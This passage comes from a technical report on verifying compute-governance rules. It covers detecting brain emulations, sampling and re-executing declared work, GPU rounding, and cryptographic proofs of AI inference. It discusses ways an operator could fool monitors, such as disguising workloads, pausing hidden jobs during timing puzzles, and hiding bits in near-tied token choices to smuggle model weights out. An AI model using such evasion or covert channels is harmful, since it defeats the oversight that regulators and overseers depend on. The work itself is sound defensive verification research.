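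The entry on user requests is the least certain for emulations, because a brain connected to a body would exchange data with it. *Embodied bidirectional simulation of a spiking cortico-basal ganglia-cerebellar-thalamic brain model* describes a brain model on Fugaku that controlled a simulated mouse on another computer and made it push and pull a lever. The two programs exchanged data throughout. An emulation employed to answer questions might also exchange data constantly, and be busier when customers were awake.

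### Signs that could give an emulation away

A straightforward emulation would look unusual in an AI data centre because it would occupy thousands of expensive accelerators and leave their arithmetic units almost unused. A chatbot generating one answer at a time also makes poor use of those units, but it reads its weights in order, whereas the emulation would make scattered memory accesses and send vast numbers of small messages. Detailed performance counters could probably reveal the difference, if the verifier could trust them. The nine coarse readings that Rahman and Tajdari used might not, because none measures how scattered the memory accesses are.

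Synchronisation is another possible sign. At natural speed, a simulation that exchanged spikes every 1.5 milliseconds of brain time would do so about 670 times a second. Readings taken once a second are far too infrequent to show this rhythm. A current probe like Kimpson's, which takes about 200,000 samples a second, is fast enough, but nobody has published a test on a brain simulation. The rhythm would also change with the emulation's speed, falling to about 21 exchanges a second at 32 times slower than life.

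An emulation also has state that it can't discard. It needs all its synapses, and its voltages must continue from where they were, so it occupies a petabyte or more of memory unless the operator pauses and saves it. A chatbot company, by contrast, can switch off half its chips on a quiet night because each chip holds a replaceable copy of the same weights. Large training runs do hold memory steadily for months, but existing classifiers can recognise their weight updates.

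The mismatch between brain simulations and the hardware may grow. Zanichelli and colleagues report that peak arithmetic speed has tripled every two years, while memory bandwidth has improved by a factor of 1.6 and the links between chips by 1.4. If those trends held for a decade, arithmetic would become about 240 times faster but memory only about ten times. An unmodified brain simulation would leave even more of the arithmetic units idle, but an operator would also have more spare arithmetic to disguise it with.

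### Why recognition could fail

All these signs indicate a large spiking network, which need not be an emulation. The human-sized network on LineShine would set off any detector built on these signs, even though its synapses are random. Pronold and colleagues point out that graph processing and in-memory databases also access memory unpredictably, so a company analysing a social network might cause false alarms too.

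Ordinary engineering can also remove the signs without any intent to deceive. Feng and colleagues send spikes early when the biological delay allows it, so most communication happens while the processors are still calculating. This speeds up the simulation and would probably also blur the rhythm of the exchanges. *Even Faster SNN Simulation with Lazy+Event-driven Plasticity and Shared Atomics* (2021) describes a way to divide the neurons into groups of about a thousand and deliver their spikes within a GPU's small, fast local memory, which greatly reduces traffic to main memory.

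In another test, Feng and colleagues stopped storing synapses. When a neuron fired, the program regenerated its synapses from a random seed, using the processor's matrix units. Memory use fell to 22% of the original. This method replaces memory look-ups with the kind of arithmetic that AI uses, but it works only because the wiring was random to begin with. A particular person's wiring is what an emulation has to preserve, and no short seed could reproduce it.

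An operator could also try to run an exact emulation as dense matrix multiplication. Two cortical neurons within a millimetre of each other have about a 10% chance of being connected. A program could store a patch of neurons that close together as a complete table of pairs, with zeros for the 90% that aren't connected. This would take about ten times as many operations as computing only the real connections, which might be feasible on chips whose arithmetic units are mostly idle. The program would have to read the whole table at every step, much as a chatbot re-reads its weights for each fragment of text, so it would be slow but would look more like AI.

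The same approach is impractical for an entire brain, because a complete table of possible connections among 86 billion neurons would have about 74 million entries for every real synapse. About half of a cortical neuron's connections go to distant targets, so much of the computation would have to remain sparse.

A learned model would be much harder to recognise. Zanichelli and colleagues discuss training a large neural network on recordings of brain activity, with few assumptions about the underlying biology. The finished model could consist entirely of dense matrix multiplications, and running it would then be physically the same as AI inference. The obstacle is a shortage of data. One analysis they cite suggests that a good model of even the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has about 300 neurons, would need almost ten times as many recordings as exist. Someone who already had a working emulation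 would largely avoid this shortage, because they could record every simulated neuron for as long as they liked.

Such a model might count only as a simulation, so whether it would break a rule on emulations depends on the rule's wording. A regulator could exclude such models, which would leave a large loophole, or include them and then have to find one unusual model among all the world's AI inference.

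The lack of labelled examples makes it hard to know how serious these problems are. A verifier could train a classifier on existing neuroscience simulations, and it might recognise a straightforward emulation. But every example would be work the regulator wants to permit, so the classifier could not learn how forbidden work differs from permitted work. One-class detection might not help either, because an operator could declare the emulation as a neuroscience simulation.

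### If one job in a thousand is an emulation

An emulation detector as accurate as Rahman and Tajdari's training detector would catch 98.9% of emulations and wrongly flag 3.06% of other workloads. Assuming this accuracy is generous, because the figures are for detecting training and nobody knows whether an emulation detector could match them.

Now suppose that a verifier checks a million jobs, of which 1,000 are emulations. The detector catches 989 and misses 11. It also flags 3.06% of the other 999,000 jobs, or about 30,570. Of roughly 31,560 alarms, only 989 are correct, or 3.1%. In general, if p is the share of jobs that are emulations, r is the detection rate and f is the false-positive rate,

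share of alarms that are correct = r p ÷ (r p + f (1 − p))

| Emulations among the jobs checked | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 63% |
| 1 in 100 | 25% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3.1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.3% |

Improving the detection rate would barely help. Even if the detector never missed an emulation, about 97% of its alarms would be false at a base rate of one in 1,000. For half the alarms to be correct, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.1%, roughly a thirtieth of the borrowed figure.

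An easier improvement is to check fewer jobs. On current estimates, a human emulation needs more than ten thousand accelerators, so the verifier could ignore much smaller jobs. If one in 20 of the remaining jobs were an emulation, most alarms would be correct. But the size estimate could be badly wrong. Zanichelli and colleagues note that a 2008 roadmap put the computing needed for a human brain anywhere between 10^15 and 10^30 operations a second, because nobody knew how much biological detail was necessary. The necessary level of detail is still unknown.

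If the detector's errors were independent, a verifier could reduce false positives by requiring two alarms in a row. The false-positive rate would fall from 3.06% to 0.0306², or about 0.09%, and 51% of double alarms would be correct even at a base rate of one in 1,000. With three alarms in a row, 97% would be correct.

But errors on the same job are unlikely to be independent. A database that resembles an emulation on Monday will probably resemble one on Tuesday, because it is still running the same program. Suppose that 1% of innocent jobs always look like emulations. However many times the test was repeated, it would still flag about 9,990 innocent jobs among the million, along with at most 1,000 real emulations, so at most about 9% of the flagged jobs would be real emulations.

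The existing experiments show both brief errors and errors that persist however long the monitor watches. Kimpson required three flagged windows out of five before raising an alarm, which helped keep brief flukes from causing alarms. Stricter and looser versions of the rule gave nearly the same results. But when Kimpson left prompt-reading out of the reference recordings, the monitor flagged every window of it, so watching longer would not have cleared that work. Rahman and Tajdari found that accuracy stayed between 98.2% and 99.0% when they lengthened the window from 15 seconds to two minutes. If most of the errors had been momentary noise, the longer window should have removed more of them.

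Repeating the classification also can't catch an emulation that looks like chatbot inference, because it will look that way every time. The verifier needs a second source of evidence that fails for different reasons, such as an attested hash of the software or a visit to the laboratory. An inspector could clear a university's neuroscience simulator once and then check only that its software and wiring file had not changed.

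### Telling a person from an animal, or from a copy

A human emulation would be easy to distinguish from a mouse emulation of the same design, because the human brain has over 1,000 times as many neurons. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a mouse brain would need one to two terabytes of memory, which would fit on 13 to 25 H100s. But the amount of computing depends on the level of detail as well as the species. The human-sized network simulated on LineShine had about 9,500 times as many neurons as the mouse cortex simulated on Fugaku, yet it did only about 3.3 times as many operations a second. Emulating a monkey brain with detailed neuron models could easily need more computing than emulating a human brain with simple ones.

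Even an exact count of the neurons would not identify the species. An elephant has about 257 billion neurons, three times as many as a person, but the neuron equations and the simulator can be the same for both. The pattern and strengths of the connections make an emulation a particular person, and no power reading or utilisation counter records them.

Physical signals could carry some information about what a simulated brain is doing. When Feng and colleagues ran their model in a condition meant to represent epilepsy, the simulated neurons fired in more irregular clusters than in the normal condition. If such clusters were large enough, they might appear in network traffic or power draw. A verifier could perhaps notice a seizure or something like sleep, but that wouldn't show whether the simulated brain was a person's or an animal's, since both have seizures and sleep.

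Telling two copies of one person apart is even harder, because their average activity stays much the same even after their experiences diverge. Emulations of two different people could look just as similar from outside if they were built to the same design. Identical copies given identical inputs might produce matching traces, but so would a backup running in step with the original for safety.

Memory use may not reveal the number of copies either. If the emulations cannot learn, their wiring never changes, so a program could store it once for all of them. Each extra copy would then need memory only for its voltages and other changing values, which in a simple model take up far less space than the synapses.

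## Re-running samples of declared work and accounting for spare capacity

Power draw and counters can suggest what kind of program a chip ran, but they cannot confirm that it did a particular calculation. To put a limit on hidden computing, Kimpson and colleagues assume that the declared work took place. A verifier can test that assumption by re-executing some of the declared work on a trusted machine and comparing the results.

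### Commit first, then sample

The operator divides its work into segments, such as one chatbot answer or one step of a training run. For each segment it records the inputs, the outputs, the code and any settings that affect the result. It keeps these records but gives the verifier their hashes, so it cannot change a record later without being caught. The verifier then picks segments at random, the operator hands over the records for those segments, and a trusted machine repeats the work.

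The operator must commit to its records before it learns which segments the verifier will pick, because otherwise it could do those honestly and falsify the rest. *ReplayAudit* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) describes a version for customers who pay another company to fine-tune a model. The company seals the records of the whole run before a public source of random numbers publishes the value that determines which segments are picked. The prototype uses locally generated random numbers instead.

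Suppose a fraction f of the records is false and the verifier repeats k segments. Each one has a probability of 1 − f of being honest, so the probability of finding at least one false record is

P = 1 − (1 − f)^k

If 1% of the records are false, the chance that 300 random samples include at least one false record is 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95%. The formula does not include the total number of records, so 300 samples work as well for a billion records as for a hundred thousand.

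Checking a large chatbot service therefore takes little computation. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, calculates that 3,200 samples would have a 96% chance of including at least one false record if one in 1,000 were false. Each sample is an exchange of 6,000 tokens, the word fragments that a language model reads and writes. For a model that uses 100 billion weights per token, re-running all 3,200 takes about 3.8 × 10^18 operations, or roughly an hour on one H100 at full speed.

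Sampling is much worse at catching rare violations. If a fraction f of the records is false, the verifier needs about 3/f samples for a 95% chance of detecting a false one. If one record in a million is false, that is about three million samples.

Training is harder to sample than inference because each step starts from the result of the previous one. If the operator tampers with one step, all the later steps can be correct calculations from the wrong starting point, so re-running them reveals nothing. In a 200-step run with one false step, checking ten steps chosen at random finds the false step 5% of the time.

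Xia and colleagues tried to improve these odds by sampling more heavily from steps where the company's reports showed unusual changes. In two tests where the company had altered the size of its weight updates, this shortened the audit by 49% and 67% compared with plain random sampling, for the same 90% chance of picking a false step. When the company had skipped updates, the reports looked normal and the audit took 38% longer. The researchers set the sample sizes using their knowledge of the false steps, which a real verifier would not have.

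### Why two honest runs can disagree

The same program often produces different numbers when it is re-run on a GPU, which makes results harder to compare. This happens because computers round after each addition, and the rounding depends on the order of the additions. *Hawkeye* (Badash, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in 16-bit arithmetic, where the largest number is 65,504. Adding 65,504, −65,504 and 1 from left to right gives 1. But if the chip adds the last two first, it gets −65,503, which the format cannot represent. It rounds this to −65,504, and the total is 0.

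A GPU splits long sums among many circuits and then combines the partial sums. The software chooses the split partly based on the batch size, the number of requests processed together. The same question can therefore produce slightly different numbers on a busy server than on a quiet one. Usually only the last digits change, but if two possible next tokens are almost tied, the model may pick a different one, and the rest of the answer can then differ too.

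*Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found that changing only the load on a server changed a model's answers to 33 of 1,319 maths problems. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) reports that four of 20 repeated runs of a fixed model on a fixed input produced different tokens.

A dishonest operator can blame rounding for a mismatch. It can also exploit the verifier's tolerance by hiding a message in its choices between nearly tied tokens. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) estimates that about 0.1 bits per token could still get through. With 200,000 GPUs writing text at full capacity, that would amount to 40 megabits a second, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte AI model in under three days. A one-petabyte emulation would take more than six years at that rate, although sending only the results of its work might need very little capacity.

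### Measuring the disagreement

One remedy is to accept small differences but measure them. This is the approach of Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*. A language model gives every possible next token a score, and the software typically adds random noise to the scores and picks the highest. If the operator and the verifier generate the noise from the same seed, they should nearly always pick the same token. The verifier runs the model over the operator's finished text and calculates, for each token,

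gap = highest noisy score − noisy score of the operator's token

The gap is zero when both pick the same token. If rounding caused a disagreement, the two tokens were almost tied and the gap is small. Running the wrong model tends to produce more and larger gaps, which show up in an average over many tokens.

In tests on three models, more than 98% of tokens matched exactly. One simulated form of cheating stored the model's weights in 4 bits each instead of 16, which uses less memory but makes the model less accurate. The method separated this from honest work almost perfectly within 300 tokens. A second version, in which the operator also supplies compressed samples of the model's internal values, needed only two tokens. However, matching internal values show only that the model could have processed the text, not that it generated it.

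The method was less sensitive when the verifier had to allow for several kinds of GPU. With one of the three models, it was then poor at detecting a 10% increase in the setting that controls how random the output is. Giving more weight to rare, large gaps solved this problem, but the verifier may not know in advance which kind of cheating to look for.

### Reproducing every rounding error

If a verifier could predict exactly how the operator's GPU rounds, it would not need to tolerate any difference between its results and the operator's. Nvidia does not fully document how its GPUs round, so Badash and colleagues fed carefully chosen numbers to the GPUs' matrix-multiplication circuits and worked out the rules from the results. The A100's circuits add up 16 products in two groups of eight, while the H100's add all 16 at once and keep one more bit of precision. Both cut off extra digits instead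 of rounding to the nearest value.

Badash and colleagues wrote these rules into a program for ordinary processors. Its results matched the GPUs' exactly on 100,000 small random multiplications. On an Apple processor, the program took 40 to 53 seconds to multiply two 4,096-by-4,096 matrices. An H100 at full speed would need about 0.14 milliseconds, so the program is around 300,000 times slower. That may be acceptable for a few samples, but the program covers only matrix multiplication and not the other steps in an AI model.

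Cankaya extended the approach to whole sections of a language model. This also required reproducing the GPU's approximations of functions such as exponentials, and the order in which Nvidia's software combines partial sums. The program predicted the intermediate values of a model with four billion weights on the A100, L40, L40S and H100. In one test on an A100, it got all 71 million values right to the last bit. The known exception was short inputs on the H100, where Nvidia's software sometimes used an undocumented kernel and 38% of the values from one step differed from the predictions.

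Cankaya also found that most of the apparent randomness in GPU results comes from missing information. Repeated runs gave identical results as long as these five things stayed the same:

1. the model of GPU
2. the exact weights
3. the way the work was divided among GPUs
4. the software versions
5. the batch size at each step

The exceptions were a few kernels in which many threads add to the same total in whatever order they finish. Operators can usually avoid these kernels in inference, but they are more common in training. Cankaya tested only inference, and only on Nvidia GPUs.

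When a verifier re-runs declared work and checks for an exact match, rounding errors can reveal undeclared work. If the operator declares a batch of four requests but adds a fifth, the last digits of the first four results may change. The verifier can detect this only by reproducing the original GPU's arithmetic. When Cankaya repeated A100 work on an H100 without correcting for the hardware, the differences between the chips hid any change in batch size. Some batch sizes also give identical results, particularly when the model is processing long prompts.

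An operator can make re-execution easier by using software whose results do not depend on which other requests are in the batch. This used to be slow. Xin and colleagues measured 1.67 to 10.3 times the normal time per token for the batch-independent versions built into two popular inference programs, but only 1.04 to 1.17 times for their own system. With such software, the output contains no trace of an undeclared request in the batch, which is a drawback for a regulator. Cankaya suggests that a regulator could require software that leaves such traces.

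### A complete record of what went in and out

Re-execution can check only the work that the operator has recorded, so the verifier will never sample a forbidden job that the operator leaves out. Cankaya and colleagues therefore propose putting a device on every cable between a data centre and the outside world to hash all the data that passes through.

When data arrives at the device, it goes through these steps:

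1. The device overwrites parts of the packet that could carry a hidden message, such as arbitrary identification numbers. The replacements are random numbers that the two parties generate together. Each commits to a number before seeing the other's, and the device combines them, so neither party controls the result.
2. It sends packets on at fixed intervals, so that their timing cannot carry a message either.
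3. It hashes the contents and sends only the hashes to the verifier.

The operator stores the contents. The verifier later picks hashes at random, and the operator must produce the matching data and show which declared work it belonged to. A secure facility then repeats that work without showing the data to the verifier.

Rival governments would probably not trust the same processor to do the hashing, so the design uses optical splitters, which divide the light in a fibre so that each party can watch the traffic without altering it. The operator can confirm that only hashes reach the verifier, and the verifier can confirm that nobody has changed them. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months, but nobody has tested the complete design in hardware. The design also depends on physical monitoring to rule out other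 ways of communicating, such as a hidden radio.

The device is meant to stop an operator from getting the results of secret work out of the building, but it does not stop the work itself. That may be enough for some rules on AI, since a secretly trained model is of limited use if it can never leave. It would not be enough for a rule on copying emulations, because a second copy running inside the building would break the rule even if none of its output left.

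### Filling the spare capacity

Even if every sampled record matches, the chip may have done other work. Re-running the samples shows how much computing the declared work needs, but not whether the remaining capacity was idle or ran a second program, such as the training that Kimpson hid beside declared inference. A second program would probably leave no trace in the declared work's rounding errors, because the two would not share a batch.

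A power meter can narrow down how much hidden work was possible. Another option is the timed puzzles of Monfared and colleagues, which a busy GPU takes longer to solve. The researchers ran them on GPUs with and without a language model running at the same time, and recorded these average solving times:

| Task | GPU | No other work | With a small model (2 GB) | With a larger model (9 GB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
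| Finding an input with a low hash | T4 | 19.0 s | 33.3 s | 51.6 s |
| Steps that must run in order | T4 | 5.1 s | 6.9 s | 9.3 s |
| Matrix multiplication | H100 | 2.3 s | 3.0 s | 3.8 s |

The steps that must run in order have the most consistent timing. In a separate test on an otherwise idle GPU, they took 5.216 seconds with a standard deviation of 0.018 seconds. A single slow answer would therefore be informative, which is not true of the hash puzzles.

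The slowdown does not reliably indicate the hidden program's size. A third model, at 12 gigabytes, delayed the ordered steps by less than the 2-gigabyte model did, probably because it used different circuits. This could make emulations hard to detect. Existing brain simulations use only 1–2% of the available arithmetic, so an emulation might barely slow down a matrix-multiplication puzzle.

The memory test, which requires a hash of data that should be in the GPU's memory, looks more suitable. In the experiments the data took up 60 gigabytes, and the answer arrived more than 350 milliseconds late if the data were on the host computer instead. On an H100 with 96 gigabytes, a model that needed 48 gigabytes pushed out some of the data and delayed the answer, but the 2- and 9-gigabyte models fitted in the remaining 36 gigabytes.

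An operator could still use those 36 gigabytes for an emulation but would need more chips. Holding one petabyte would take about 28,000 chips, compared with 10,400 if all the memory were free. However, the declared work also needs memory, so the verifier could not claim 60 gigabytes on every chip.

The declared work slows the puzzles too, so the verifier has to know how much delay to expect from it. An operator might also pause a hidden program whenever a puzzle arrived. Pausing would not help with the memory test, because the operator would still have to copy the data back. The compute puzzles also slow legitimate work if they run continuously, while the memory test barely affects it. Monfared and colleagues did not set alarm thresholds or measure the false-alarm rate. They call their measurements "heuristic indicators of usage" and say these are not proofs.

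### Repeating part of an emulation

Nobody has tried re-execution on an emulation. The closest comparison is AI training, because in both cases each step depends on the one before. Xia and colleagues found that repeating a model's training required saving its weights, the running averages used to update them, the position in the training data and the state of the random-number generator. With all of these saved, they exactly repeated 2,100 training steps on models with 7 to 14 billion weights.

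For an emulation, the saved state would have to include every synapse, every voltage and every spike still on its way between neurons. The verifier would also need a precisely timed record of everything the emulation sensed during the segment.

If the operator saves a one-petabyte state every minute, it would need to store 1,440 petabytes a day. Saving only what changed since the last save might reduce this considerably. Saving less often would also reduce it, but would make each segment longer. With hourly saves, a day would have only 24 segments, and the verifier would have to repeat most of the day to check a reasonable number of them.

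With one-minute segments, checking 300 means re-running five hours of the emulation. To do this at the original speed, the verifier would need about as much hardware as the operator, which on present estimates is more than ten thousand accelerators. If only one of the day's segments were false, the verifier would have just a 21% chance of finding it. An operator who secretly edited the emulation's memories once that day would therefore probably go undetected, because the edit would make only one segment false and everything after it would follow correctly from the edited state.

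Rounding could also matter more than it does for a language model. A tiny error might push one neuron's voltage over its threshold, and the extra spike would affect thousands of others. DiFR keeps small errors from building up by checking each token using the operator's own text up to that point. An emulation has no equivalent of that text unless the operator records its internal activity in great detail, so the verifier would probably need an exact match.

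Even an exact match would not rule out a second copy. If the operator ran two copies on the same inputs, one set of records would be correct for both.

Re-execution also gives the verifier the emulated person's saved state, which contains their memories and would let the verifier start another copy. *EigenAI* (Alves, Stephens and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to protect chatbot conversations during re-execution. The operator publishes encrypted records, and several parties each hold part of the decryption key. They release their parts only to a trusted execution environment that has attested to its software. The environment then repeats the work and reports whether the output matches. For an emulation, that environment would have to extend across thousands of accelerators, and the person's privacy would depend on attestation that a state might be able to break.

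Each repeat would run the same mind again, even under encryption. If emulations are conscious, the person might live through the sampled minutes again, including any that were painful. The verifier would then have to delete the copy or keep it, and Shulman's worry about short-lived copies applies to those made by regulators too. A rule against copying would need an exemption for these checks, and someone would have to make sure the verifier did not abuse it.

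## Cryptographic proofs that a stated program ran

A verifier who checks work by re-executing it needs hardware like the operator's and access to the operator's data. A proof of computation can avoid both requirements. The operator produces a file showing that a stated program gave a stated output, and an ordinary processor can check this file, in some cases within seconds. Such proofs are possible because checking an answer often takes far less work than finding it.

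### Checking a multiplication without repeating it

Most of the arithmetic in an AI model is matrix multiplication. Suppose an operator claims that AB = C, where A, B and C are n-by-n tables of numbers. Repeating the multiplication by the standard method takes about 2n³ operations. In 1977 the computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds published a faster check. The verifier picks a column r of n random zeros and ones and compares A(Br) with Cr. Because Br is a single column, the check needs only three multiplications of a table by a column, or about 6n² operations in total.

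For example, let A have the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and let B have the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The true product has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). The operator falsely claims 51 for the last entry. There are four possible choices of r:

| r | A(Br) | Cr | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | Error missed |
| (1, 0) | (19, 43) | (19, 43) | Error missed |
| (0, 1) | (22, 50) | (22, 51) | Error caught |
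| (1, 1) | (41, 93) | (41, 94) | Error caught |

One test misses a wrong product at most half the time, whatever the size of the tables. If C is wrong, then AB − C has some nonzero entry d. Switching the random digit that multiplies d from 0 to 1 changes the difference between the two sides by d in one entry, so the sides can match for at most one value of that digit. After k independent tests, the chance of missing the error is at most 2^−k, which is less than one in a million for k = 20. For tables with 4,096 rows and columns, 20 tests take about 1/70 as many operations as the multiplication.

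Freivalds' test needs exact arithmetic, because rounding on a GPU can make A(Br) and Cr differ even when C was computed honestly. The verifier must also hold all three tables, including the model's weights, and the test covers only multiplication. Modern proofs can handle whole programs and keep the weights secret, but Badash and colleagues note that these proofs also assume the computation has only one possible result.

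### From a program to a list of equations

The operator first rewrites the program as equations, called constraints, that all hold only if every step was correct. Additions and multiplications are already equations. The constraint b(b − 1) = 0 forces b to be 0 or 1, which could record whether a simulated neuron fired. Rounding takes a little more work. To divide 23 by 8 and round to the nearest whole number, the operator supplies a quotient c and a remainder u, with u between 0 and 7, such that

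23 + 4 = 8c + u

Only c = 3 and u = 3 satisfy this. For functions with no simple equation, such as exponentials, the operator shows that each input-output pair appears in a public table.

*Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes a system that produces such proofs for language models. The system replaces the model's floating-point arithmetic with whole numbers and exact rounding rules. It uses a public table with 67 million rows, and a proof covering 4,096 tokens of a model with 32 billion weights involves about 10^11 look-ups.

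Proof systems usually do arithmetic modulo a prime number, so values wrap around like the hours on a clock. Modulo 7, for instance, 3 × 4 equals 5, so an operator could pass off 5 as the true product. Sable's prime is about 2.1 billion, which makes the arithmetic fast but is small enough for a language model's sums to approach it. Solberg therefore limits the size of each value to rule out wrapping. These limits have to be exactly right. In one test, a forgery that changed every token a small model produced would have passed if a single constraint had been slightly different.

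### From the equations to a short proof

Next, the operator commits to every value in the calculation. It hashes the values in groups, hashes those hashes in pairs, and continues until one hash remains. If the operator later reveals a value and the neighbouring hashes on the path to the top, the verifier can confirm that the value was part of the original commitment.

Checking a few raw values at random would probably miss a rare false one, as with sampled records. So the operator first stretches the list with an error-correcting code, which spreads any change across many positions. Suppose the list is 3, 5. Extending the straight line through these two values gives 3, 5, 7, 9. If the second value were 6, the result would be 3, 6, 9, 12, which differs in three of the four positions. Real systems use curves through far more points. Sable doubles the length of each list, so any two different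 lists disagree in more than half their positions after stretching.

The verifier still has to know that the values satisfy billions of constraints. One way is to write each constraint so that it should equal zero, multiply it by a random number, and add up the results. The total should be zero, and a violated constraint almost certainly makes it something else. The verifier cannot add up billions of terms, but it can check the total through a procedure called sumcheck. In each round:

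1. The operator splits the list in half and states the total of each half.
2. The verifier checks that the two totals add up to the claimed total, and sends back a random number t.
3. The operator combines the halves into one list of half the length, where each new entry is (1 − t) times an entry from the first half plus t times the matching entry from the second. The verifier combines the two stated totals in the same way to get the new claimed total.

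Suppose the list is 2, 5, 1, 4, which totals 12, and the operator claims 13. The halves total 7 and 5, so the operator has to misstate at least one of them, for example by claiming 7 and 6. If the verifier picks t = 3, the new claimed total is −2 × 7 + 3 × 6 = 4. The new list is −1, 2, which totals 1, so the claim is still false. Only one value of t would have made it true, and real systems choose t from an enormous range. A list of 10^11 entries shrinks to a single entry in 37 rounds, and the verifier checks that entry against the commitment.

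The operator can turn this exchange into a file by replacing each random challenge with a hash of everything it has sent so far. It cannot know a challenge until it has fixed the message that determines it, and the verifier can recompute every hash. An operator could still try many messages, hoping for a favourable challenge, so the chance of success on each attempt must be very small. Solberg puts it at about 2^−103 for Sable, including the effect of a small puzzle that adds computation to each attempt.

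A proof system is sound if anyone with a feasible amount of computing power has only a negligible chance of getting a proof of a false statement accepted. A succinct proof is much smaller than the computation it describes, and checking it is much faster than rerunning the computation.

### How the weights stay secret

In a proof about a language model, the public statement usually consists of the model's design, the prompt, the answer and a commitment to the weights. The weights are private. The verifier learns that the operator has weights that match the commitment and produce that answer from that prompt.

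The commitment has to be binding, meaning the operator cannot later find different weights that match it. To hide the weights as well, the operator mixes in random numbers before hashing. Without the random numbers, anyone who guessed the weights could confirm the guess by hashing it.

A proof is zero-knowledge if the verifier learns nothing from it except that the statement is true. Formally, someone who does not know the weights but can choose the verifier's challenges in advance must be able to fake a proof indistinguishable from a real one. A real proof therefore cannot contain information about the weights. These fakes do not undermine soundness, because a real operator cannot choose the challenges.

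Sable's proofs are not zero-knowledge. Each reveals a little about the calculation, and Solberg estimates that about 20,000 of them would expose a private model's weights. He therefore recommends the current version only for models whose weights are already public. FlashProve, which Anthropic built with researchers at EPFL, MIT and StarkWare, hides the weights. According to Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, committing to the weights of a 400-billion-weight model takes about 39 minutes, and one commitment covers roughly 16 million requests.

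### What proofs of AI inference cost

Sun, Li and Zhang published zkLLM, an early system for large models, in 2024. Karvonen and colleagues report that it took 986 seconds to compute commitments and then 803 seconds to prove one forward pass of the 13-billion-weight Llama 2. A data-centre GPU can run the pass itself in under a second, so the slowdown was probably a thousandfold or more. Proving became faster in systems designed around language models, but general-purpose tools remained slower. A 2025 compiler that can convert many kinds of model needed about 2,646 seconds per token for the 7-billion-weight Llama 2.

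*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured zkLLM's performance on that smaller model. The table shows those results alongside two systems from November 2026. The slowdown is relative to running the model without a proof.

| System and model | Work covered | Proving time | Proof size | Time to check | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM, Llama 2 (7 billion weights) | One forward pass | 388 s | 0.18 MB | 2.4 s | Around 1,000 or more (estimate) |
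| FlashProve, Llama 4 Maverick (400 billion, about 17 billion used per token) | 1,024 tokens | About 9 s, averaged over a batch | 19 MB | 17 s | 72–94 |
| Sable, Qwen2.5 (32 billion) | 4,096 tokens | 92.5 s | 141 MB | 19 s | 50, or about 90 against a faster standard version |
| Sable, Qwen2.5 (32 billion) | 16,384 tokens | 398 s | 362 MB | 40 s | 41 |

FlashProve and Sable each used one GPU. At a rental price of $2.50 an hour, Sable's 4,096-token proof costs 6.4 cents. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* that the only earlier proof of Llama 4 Maverick took 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens. FlashProve is over 5,000 times faster, though some of the speedup could be due to different hardware.

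The two newer systems, FlashProve and Sable, prove different things. By default, a FlashProve proof covers a window of up to 1,024 tokens but checks only whether the model would choose one particular token next. An optional setting checks every token of a reply against a looser standard. FlashProve doesn't check random sampling, and its proof still passes if an operator cuts a reply short. Sable covers every generated token, the random sampling and the stopping rule.

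Both systems prove the output of a whole-number version of the model, so the operator has to serve that version to its users. Sable's version of Qwen2.5 picks the same next token as the original at 86.3% of positions in a standard text. Its versions of two newer Qwen models score 1.4 to 1.7 points lower than the originals on tests of general knowledge and school mathematics. A company might accept these differences for an audited service but would probably object to a rule requiring whole-number versions everywhere.

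A mistake in the software could also undermine the guarantee. The FlashProve team used Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics, to prove the protocol sound and zero-knowledge. The team also wrote a slow reference checker in Lean, and the faster checker meant for daily use gave the same result on every test proof. But Pogorelec reports that the team does not promise that the paper, the Lean protocol and the running code match exactly. A regulator could use the slow checker for disputed cases.

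Other methods need much less computation but give weaker evidence. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* describes one in which the operator commits to all the model's intermediate values, which takes 5.8 milliseconds, and then reveals the values and weights along a sampled path through the network. The proof is about 3.4 MB and takes 12 milliseconds to check. However, the verifier sees some of the weights, and an operator who changed only a small part of the calculation could escape a random check.

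### Proofs of training

A proof of training would link the commitment to a finished model's weights with commitments to the data and code that produced them. It would have to cover the backward pass and weight updates as well as the forward pass, over the enormous number of steps in a long run.

*zkLLMPoT* (2026) describes a system for models with 0.125 to 13 billion weights. Its proving times add up benchmarks of separate operations, run on an A100 with artificial data and a single 512-token sequence. They are useful for comparing designs but do not show that anyone can prove a full training run. In April 2026, Ansari named proof of training among the mechanisms that treaties need most and that are least mature. FlashProve and Sable came later but cover only inference.

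Even if training could be proved at Sable's 50-fold slowdown, proving a 90-day run on the same chips would take another 4,500 days, or more than 12 years. Proving only a random sample of steps would take less computation, but would have the same weakness as re-executing a sample.

### An estimate for a brain simulation

Nobody has published a proof covering a brain simulation, so the figures here are rough estimates. Based on figures from Zanichelli and colleagues, a human emulation running at natural speed would need at least ten thousand accelerators. If proving it took 50 to 90 times as much GPU time as running it, as with language models, one day of emulated life would take 50 to 90 days to prove on the same hardware. Proving the emulation as fast as it ran would take another 500,000 to 900,000 accelerators.

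Proving a brain simulation could take more computation than estimated. Proof systems are especially efficient for large matrix multiplications, where the work of proving grows more slowly than the work of multiplying, much as in Freivalds' test. A brain simulation instead consists of a huge number of small updates, and the operator would have to commit to the values from each one.

Sable's 4,096-token proof commits to about 1.2 × 10^11 values in 92.5 seconds, or 1.3 billion a second. Updating 86 billion simple neurons every 0.1 milliseconds requires 8.6 × 10^14 updates per second of brain activity. If each update produced five values, one GPU would need about 39 days to prove one second of activity. Ten thousand GPUs would need nearly six minutes, about 340 times slower than real time. More detailed neuron models would take longer to prove, although a proof system designed for brain simulations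 might reduce the time.

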